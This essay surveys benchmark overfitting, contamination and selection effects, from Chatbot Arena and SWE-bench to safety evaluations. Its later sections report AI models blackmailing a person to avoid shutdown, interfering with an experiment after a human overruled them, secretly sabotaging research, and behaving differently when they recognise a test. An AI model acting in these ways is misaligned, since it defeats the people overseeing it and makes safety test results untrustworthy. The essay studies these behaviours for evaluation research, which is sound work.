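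In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find tests that the leaderboard did not show, they also collected 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 and traced anonymous entries to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. Developers could withhold the scores of variants they decided not to release.

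The researchers simulated how much keeping the best of several variants could raise a score. They invented a family of models with an average score of 1200, drew a number of variants from it, and kept the best. In the main text they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but in the summary they report about 100 points from ten. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, these gains imply very different standard deviations, about 27 points (50 ÷ 1.87) and about 65 points (100 ÷ 1.54).

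"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the live Chatbot Arena site. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they entered two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different late versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

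Arena's operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also objects that the simulated figures depend on a spread the researchers chose, and that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores differed only by noise.

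LMArena is right about the simulation. It shows that selection raises scores, but not how much it raises them on the real site. A rough calculation also supports LMArena's figure of 11 points. After 3,000 votes against an equally strong opponent, the standard error in a model's win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 points on Arena's scale. The best of 50 equal variants would, on average, gain 2.25 times that by chance, or about 14 points.

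The experiment with identical copies is still informative, because ordinary noise benefits a developer with many entries. If the margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points from noise. That is more than the 17-point gap between the two copies in the experiment, which had four models ranked between them. The gain would fade after release, but if Arena pools old and new votes, half of it would remain when the model had as many new votes as old ones. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

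The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as it has capacity for. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew private testing was an option. LMArena does not dispute the count of 27 in its listed objections.

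Collecting new votes can correct a score that was raised by luck, but not one that was raised by tuning the model on Arena's requests. Arena gives developers the requests that visitors send to their models, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In January 2025, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

Singh and colleagues tested how training on Arena data affects scores by training three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, the copies beat a reference model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively, with another AI model as the judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the copy with the most Arena data scored 65.9%, slightly below the 66.5% of the copy with none.

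LMArena objects that a fixed set of questions scored by an AI judge differs from Chatbot Arena, so nobody has shown that training on Arena data more than doubles a model's success there. The objection is fair, but the experiment does show that training on Arena-style requests can greatly improve a model's answers to them without improving its general knowledge.

Llama 4 shows why this matters more than luck. In April 2025, Meta took second place on Arena with an experimental version of Maverick tuned for conversation. The downloadable version was different and ranked far lower when Arena tested it later. More votes would only have given a more precise score for a model the public could not get. LMArena's correction therefore deals with the smaller part of the problem. It does not answer the criticism that a developer could try dozens of variants, enter the one voters liked best, and release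 another.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt old tests

If developers routinely overfitted their models to public tests, scores should fall sharply on new questions. Researchers have checked this several times, with mixed results. The models they tested are now outdated, but the methods still apply.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two tests that image-recognition researchers had used for almost a decade. They took new pictures from the same sources, gave workers the same labelling instructions, and retested models from the whole period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a test with smaller pictures. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

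A fall of this kind has three possible parts:

old score − new score = inflation from tuning + difference in difficulty + chance

With 10,000 new pictures, chance could account for about one point. To separate the other two parts, the researchers compared older and newer models. Developers had had more time to tune the newer models to the old test, so if tuning caused the fall, those models should have gained little on the new pictures. Instead, each additional point on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, and the rankings barely changed.

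Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They measured a picture's difficulty by the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object in its label. Models scored about 2 points better on another test they built, from the pictures with the highest agreement, than on the original. Average accuracy on that test was 14 points higher than on the version they had matched to the original, although both had correct labels. The researchers could not rule out that tuning had inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

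*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) also traced a flaw in their matching to noise in the agreement figures. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so a picture that eight out of ten accepted may be one that only 60% of all workers would accept. Selecting pictures by measured agreement lets in many whose agreement was high by chance. The new test can then be harder than the old one even though the measured averages match. The same selection effect inflates the score of the best of ten checkpoints.

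The result for language models was less reassuring. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They hired people to write the problems without AI help, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

They then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. Given five problems, one of them new, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was no harder and perhaps slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

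The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Scores fell for the Phi and Mistral families at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to drop further, which suggests contamination. Scores for the leading 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hardly fell. Much of the ability was real even in models whose scores dropped. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

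GSM1k could not detect practice on similar problems, however, because its problems have the same form as those in GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of such practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to mention adding test-like material to their training data. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

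The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing them on MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, after which the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. They also recreated the original gap by giving the additional training to only some of the older models.

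Another of their experiments suggests that the form of the question mattered more than leaked answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage when the models scored each possible answer as a continuation of the text, but an advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorizing the content would probably have helped in both forms.

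Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating, and a customer who needs school mathematics may welcome it. But a model may lead on a test because of more practice rather than a better method of building models, and the difference matters to anyone forecasting progress. Their remedy requires computing time, suitable training data, and access to the weights, so outsiders cannot fully apply it to closed models.

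These results are compatible. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same fixed set of pictures, so developers had few ways to prepare them for the test. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so they can prepare one model for a test far more than another, and the rankings can change when all the models get the same preparation.

### The 2026 audits of SWE-bench

More recent evidence concerns SWE-bench, a programming test that gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and the code as it was before the repair. The model has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had engineers remove faulty tasks, and in August 2024 it published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability.

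In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Many hidden tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that were not requested in the bug report.

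The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI selected because models struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so a further gain of a point or two would be little evidence of better programming.

OpenAI also found contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which was not clearly specified in the task, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced the setting. If the model solved all 31 tasks from memory, this raised its score by 6.2 points, though it may have guessed some of the solutions.

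OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Newer models may have learned from the same public code.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better than they are. But the evidence also counted against OpenAI's own model, and others have found similar problems. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check in which about a third of successful repairs were for tasks whose description or comments already contained the solution. A model can benefit from this without having seen the task in training.

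*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much contamination raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by removing the tasks its researchers judged contaminated. The ten best entries lost up to 11.8% of their score, enough to take an entry from 80% to about 71%. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, all ten lost more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks. This suggests that models rely more on memory when a problem is hard. These losses are not exact measures of contamination's effect, because the remaining tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

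OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which its own check had found less contamination. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of this benchmark, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two reviews. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers, working five to a task, found 249 in the other. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

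Overly strict tests make scores too low by rejecting correct repairs, while tests with gaps make them too high by accepting incomplete ones. Models often passed broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken ones. By the agents' count, at least 56 did.

Incomplete tests can't account for all of these passes. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes came from tasks with other faults, such as requirements missing from the description. The model may have guessed those requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them from training, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly. OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding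 Leaderboards*), so outsiders cannot recalculate any model's score on the sound tasks.

Ganhotra also found that developers keep reporting scores they have reason to doubt. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 put an asterisk beside its SWE-bench Pro score to warn of memorisation, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. He argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Private benchmarks can avoid leaks, but outsiders cannot check what their scores mean, as with the 73.1% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 on its internal "Expert-SWE" test.

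### Looking for contamination directly

A developer can search its own training data for benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Checking for the same meaning is important because a search for identical text would miss a paraphrase. Such a check covers only the data the developer added, not what the underlying model had already learned.

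Outsiders cannot search a model's training data, so they have to infer contamination from its answers, which is much less reliable. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) compared how well five leading models continued passages from benchmarks with how well they continued passages written too recently for them to have seen. The method failed on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because they usually replied as a chat assistant instead of continuing the text. It found no sign that any of the five had memorised MMLU, even though MMLU has been public for years. The models may not have memorised it, or the method may have been unable to detect it.

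Another approach is to ask the model for a solution several times in separate conversations. *Cross-Context Verification* is based on the premise that a memorised solution will be the same each time, while real problem-solving produces some variety. This seems more useful for long repairs than for short ones, since a simple bug may have only one obvious repair.

Even when models show clear signs of knowing the test material, removing it may not change which models rank highest. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 optimisation problems from published papers, checked whether models knew the papers by giving them only the title and asking them to describe the problem and the method. It then removed every task for which any model seemed to know the paper, which left 74. Some models in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the leaders stayed the same. This check cannot prove that a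 model used a paper it recognised, or that it never saw a paper it failed to describe. Measuring how far the score falls on new questions is therefore more informative.

### Running the check

The evaluator needs a fresh test as difficult as the old one. People should write the questions after the model's training data ends, following the original test's instructions, and the evaluator should keep them private. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish their new test, GSM1k, by a set date or once several open models had mastered it, so that others could check their work. They kept some questions in reserve because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer.

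To confirm that the two tests are equally difficult, the evaluator can give both to people, or to models too old to have been trained on either. If difficulty ratings helped decide which questions to include, the evaluator should collect new ratings afterwards, because some questions will have been selected partly by chance errors in their original ratings.

The next step is to calculate the gap and its margin of error. Suppose a model scores 78% on 500 old questions and 70% on 500 new ones. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500), or 2.8 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 5.4 points, so the true gap probably lies between 2.6 and 13.4 points.

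Some of that gap may come from harder questions. Suppose an old model that could not have been tuned or selected for either test falls from 62% to 59%. Subtracting this 3-point drop from the gap leaves 5 points of possible inflation. But the old model's scores also have errors, and if all the errors are independent, the margin of error grows to about 8 points, so the evaluator can't conclude that there was any inflation. Using four times as many questions would halve the margin to about 4 points, just small enough to detect 5 points of inflation. The real margin is often smaller because both models answer the same questions. The evaluator can estimate it by repeatedly drawing random samples of the questions and recalculating the difference.

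The developer should also disclose how many versions it tested. If it chose the best of ten versions on the 500 old questions, luck alone could account for up to about 3 of the 5 points. To check for practice, the evaluator must also change the form of the questions, for example by removing the answer choices from a multiple-choice test. If the weights are available, giving every model the same additional training is a stronger check.

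A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping two tests. It uses the first as often as it likes to compare checkpoints and adjust the training. It runs the second only once, after choosing the version to release and making all changes to it, and publishes the result even if it is disappointing. If the developer then changes the model because of that result, the next version needs a new held-out test.

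## Checking whether safety training holds beyond the safety test

Customers tend to find out when a developer has tuned a model to a capability test, because a company that buys a model for its programming score will notice within days if it can't program. Safety tests are meant to detect behaviour that is rare in ordinary use but harmful when it happens, so a test may be the only warning the developer gets. If the developer trains the model against that test, the model can pass it and still have the problem.

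Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs in each of ten kinds of situation, and the developer's test covers only one kind. The test result of 20% is a fair estimate for all ten. The developer then trains the model on the tested kind until it misbehaves there in only 1% of runs. If its behavior in the other nine doesn't change, the average over all ten is still 18.1%, but the test now shows 1%. The model is slightly safer, but the test no longer gives the developer a fair estimate of how often it misbehaves across all ten.

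### Training against the blackmail test

Anthropic has studied this problem in its own models. In 2025 it published tests for what it calls agentic misalignment. Each test makes a model an agent in a fictional organisation, where it can act unethically to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, and can blackmail them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the person in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter of Anthropic's two accounts of its attempt to train this behaviour away.

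*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three. Anthropic had finished pretraining this model before it published the tests, so the pretraining data could not have included the published tests.

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to those in the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They ran the model on these, used another model to discard the runs in which it misbehaved, and trained on about 10,000 of the rest. Although every example showed the model declining the unethical option, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

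Next, the researchers changed the answers. While generating the examples, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, then deleted those instructions before training. The resulting answers tended to include ethical reasons for declining. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%. The researchers repeated some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples per dataset and got similar results, so the benefit of giving reasons did not depend on the amount of data.

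Finally, they trained the model on conversations quite unlike the test. In these, a user describes an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model has no tools and faces no temptation itself. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations matched the result of the large set of imitation scenarios.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions on the test |
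|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Imitation scenarios, model declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Imitation scenarios, model declines and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last step of making the advice set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so choosing the right subject was not enough on its own.

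The test can't distinguish the models in the last two rows, but Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader set of audits not used in the training, can. On an older version of the assessment, the advice-trained model had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour, but training on imitation scenarios did not improve the result. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

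Anthropic's product Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on imitation scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, which did not have this training. The models also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments, where the researchers varied only the training data.

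Anthropic makes an exception for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its rules). It considers direct training sensible for these faults because the test covers more or less the whole problem. The blackmail test covered only a sample of a much wider fault. A developer can't always tell in advance whether a fault is narrow, so it needs a second test even when the fault looks narrow.

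The researchers traced the fault to the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests had the model use tools. Small details of the setting also mattered. In one sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training made the model improve faster on the tests, even though it never needed the tools. A safety test that uses only one name and one setting can therefore miss a lot of unsafe behavior.

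Anthropic designed, ran and graded this study, and it has an interest in showing that its newer training works. But it also reported an unflattering result about Sonnet 4.5, a model it sold. A smaller concern is that the researchers compared many datasets on the same three scenarios, so some of the differences between the best ones may be luck. They treat 1% and 2% as equal within the margin of error, but a fall from 22% to 1% is far too large to be luck.

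### New scenarios after a perfect score

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the original test, according to Anthropic. These scores don't measure how the models behave in scenarios nobody had written yet.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Anthropic and UK AISI, looked for misaligned behavior in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They used Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models in simulated conversations and workplaces. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent in an AI laboratory and has objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's self-description, but the project leader has overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models.

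Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 13 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Each time, the model told the team what it had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Open interference is less serious than blackmail or secret sabotage, and some readers may sympathise with it. But the agent still overrode the people in charge, and the old test's results did not suggest that it would.

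These rates do not estimate how often the models would interfere in real work, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures. They refined this scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have raised those two models' rates. Twenty runs is also too few to measure the rates precisely. Under the type of interval the researchers use, 5 failures in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate from 11% to 47%, and even a model with no failures could have a true rate of up to 16%.

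### Safety filters on public and new prompts

The standard collections of harmful prompts are public, so a company can train its safety filter on them or tune the filter until it does well on them. Young (2025) checked for this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by testing ten downloadable filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. A filter was right if it blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one.

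Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts, the best result, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 points (from 56.2% to 49.7%), although a chart in the same paper lists it as 6.3.

This comparison is distorted because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones. A filter that blocked nothing would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, a drop of more than 30 points without any overfitting. Young's published totals can be used to estimate the scores on harmful prompts alone.

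| Filter | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (calculated) | Harmful new prompts caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The calculated figures are ranges because the paper does not report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each filter allowed. Its list of sources also contains 100 more harmless prompts than its total, but the published accuracy figures fit the total. Most or all of the 28-point drop for ShieldGemma-9B, a Google filter, comes from the mix of prompts. The drop for Qwen3Guard is real, and at least 53 points. Granite Guardian shows no clear drop, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set.

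Young thinks the gaps suggest overfitting to the public prompts, and possibly contamination, but he accepts that they don't prove either. Most of the public prompts in his examples state a harmful aim outright, while the new ones place it in a plausible professional setting. He also points out that prompts written for the study may favour styles of attack he expected to succeed.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One example of a new prompt that filters should have caught is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, or tricking people into giving away access. A company training its staff might ask this, so a filter that allows it may be right.

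With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance could explain all of Granite Guardian's drop but only a fraction of Qwen3Guard's, which is the largest. Qwen3Guard's public score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles requests in a professional setting. The cause of its drop is still uncertain, but a third set of prompts, newly written in the blunt style of the public collections, could help settle it. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of those, the style of the other new prompts would explain the drop, and if it caught far fewer, overfitting to the public prompts would be the better explanation.

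### Automated judges and incoherent answers

A gap between scores on two safety tests can also come from the grading. Most safety tests produce too many answers for people to read, so another model judges them. These judges can be wrong when an answer makes no sense.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models, meaning they trained finished models further for a particular task. They asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and had Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety filter from Meta, judge the answers. Some models had learned to answer multiple-choice science or yes-or-no questions so thoroughly that they also answered the harmful questions with a single letter or word.

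Llama Guard judged many of these single-letter replies unsafe, although they can't help anyone commit a crime. In one of the models, the measured harm rate rose as the answers became less coherent. A developer who looked only at the harm rate would have concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the model's safety, when it had damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Conversely, if a judge counted every answer without harmful content as safe, a developer could improve the safety score by breaking the model.

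The choice of judge matters even when answers are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which checks for harmful content, with a judge that checks for compliance, and the two gave different results for how fine-tuning had changed the models. In Young's study, Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts when used as a filter. Judging an answer is a different task from judging a request, but that result is a reason to check Llama Guard's judgments against human ones.

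Random variation in training adds further noise to safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models several times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A developer who trained five versions and published only the safest could report an improvement of several percentage points by luck alone.

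### Models that recognise a test

Even careful scoring on well-chosen scenarios can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. This is called evaluation awareness. Researchers have several ways to measure it, but each misses some cases.

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognize tests is to show it transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Leading models do this well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But a model that can spot a test when asked may not have considered whether it was being tested while it did the task.

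Another method is to have a judge read what the model wrote and look for signs that it suspected a test. The results depend on what counts as a sign. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 7, and its judge counted remarks about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" even if the model never mentioned a formal evaluation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a scale from 0 to 3 and told the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. Awareness rates from two reports are comparable only if both used the same scale and instructions.

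The third method examines the model's internal calculations, which requires access to the weights. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At a chosen layer of the model, they recorded the internal numbers, or activations, for both prompts and averaged the difference:

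v = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

The result is a direction in the model's activation space. To score a new prompt, the researchers measured how far its activations lay along this direction. A high score means the prompt looks like real use to the model, and a low score means it looks like a test.

They tried this on six open-weight models, with real conversations from a public collection called WildChat and questions from a test of honesty. Given one prompt of each kind, the method correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% by guessing. That figure comes from picking the best of many layers in each model, which inflates it slightly. The two kinds of prompt may also differ in style and subject, so the method could be detecting those differences rather than an idea of being tested. A check with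 random directions suggests that the result is at least not a general property of the activations.

For every model, the judge found no stated suspicion of a test in at least 93.9% of answers. The internal score hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction could produce. An answer that doesn't mention a test is therefore not proof that the model failed to detect it.

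Awareness can grow during training. Heidari and colleagues could examine the Olmo models at several stages because their developer publishes intermediate checkpoints. The share of the larger model's answers that showed some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 3.4% after the first stage of post-training and 6.1% after training for step-by-step reasoning. A safety test that worked on an early checkpoint may therefore be less reliable on the finished model.

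### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness distorts a safety score only if the model acts on it, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the 2025 report that introduced the blackmail test, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. This is only a correlation, since something else about a run could have affected both the statement and the behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises work by Schoen and colleagues that tested for a causal effect. They inserted thoughts about being tested into a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed.

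Other researchers found less of an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In Lynch and colleagues' laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. There were too few runs to show a difference, but Gemini showed no sign of behaving better when it suspected a test.

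The findings may differ because the models and tests differ. A tester can't assume either result for a new model, and the possible error is large. Suppose a model recognises a test in 60% of runs and misbehaves in 2% of those runs and 12% of the others. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12%, or 6%. In real use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, the rate would be 12%. The tester could report only the runs in which the model shows no sign of suspicion, but Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that in some of those it would have recognised the test without saying so.

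Researchers can study how a model recognises a test without saying so by building a habit into it. One team trained a model to write type hints (notes in a program that state what kind of data it handles) during tests and to leave them out in real use. Researchers can tell from the type hints that the model has recognised a test, even if it never mentions one in its reasoning. When the team adjusted the model's activations to make the situation look more like real use, the model wrote fewer type hints. This method suits research better than routine testing, because a developer can't know in advance how a product will change its behaviour during a test.

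Heidari and colleagues cite documents in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report evaluation awareness in proprietary models. In one case, described in a 2026 Anthropic document, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment. The model had stated so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Withholding an assessment gives the public less information than a score would, but it is better than publishing a low misbehaviour rate that nobody can interpret.

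### Tests built from production traffic

One remedy is to test the model on situations that really occurred, which OpenAI does with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes past conversations from production traffic, with privacy protections, removes the old model's last answer, and has the new model answer instead. It then counts how often the new model misbehaves to predict how often it will do so after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks the prediction by making the same count on real traffic.

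The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded their predictions before they saw the results, so they could not adjust the method to fit the results.

The fairest comparison is with a forecast that takes much less work, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the simulation beat this forecast in 8 of 11 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, adds that the simulation got the direction of such changes right 92% of the time in the GPT-5.4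 study, while predictions from a set of deliberately challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

The simulation also matched the level of evaluation awareness in real traffic much more closely than traditional tests did, probably because its conversations come from real users and contain few cues that reveal a test.

The main weakness of replaying conversations is that it can miss rare dangers. If a tester replays 100,000 conversations and finds no case of some misbehaviour, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trials). A service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce up to 3,000 cases in that time. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* therefore recommends traditional tests for dangers that are severe but rare, and simulation for those common enough to appear in ordinary traffic.

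Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. When a new model issues a command the old one did not, no real result exists, so the tester has to invent a believable one. Past traffic is also a poor guide to what people will do with abilities the old model lacked. Production traffic is private, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's reported count or use public collections such as WildChat, whose conversations may not resemble the product's current use.

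### Tuning with several tests held back

A developer that uses safety tests to find and fix faults still needs a test whose results are meaningful. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a useful example because its experiment put extreme pressure on the tests. The researchers had AI agents try a total of 1,601 training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks.

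For each fault, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, though never the questions. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark. When the researchers let the agents tune to one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

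The study did use held-out tests, in two layers.

| Test | Use in the study | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five visible benchmarks | The agents raised their scores on these | That the tuning worked on its targets |
| One hidden benchmark | The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods | That the improvement carries over, with some inflation for the chosen method |
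| Petri audit | The researchers ran it after the choice | That the improvement holds in fresh scenarios |

For all ten faults, the method that led on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. This comparison came before any choice based on the hidden scores, so such choices did not inflate the result. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case.

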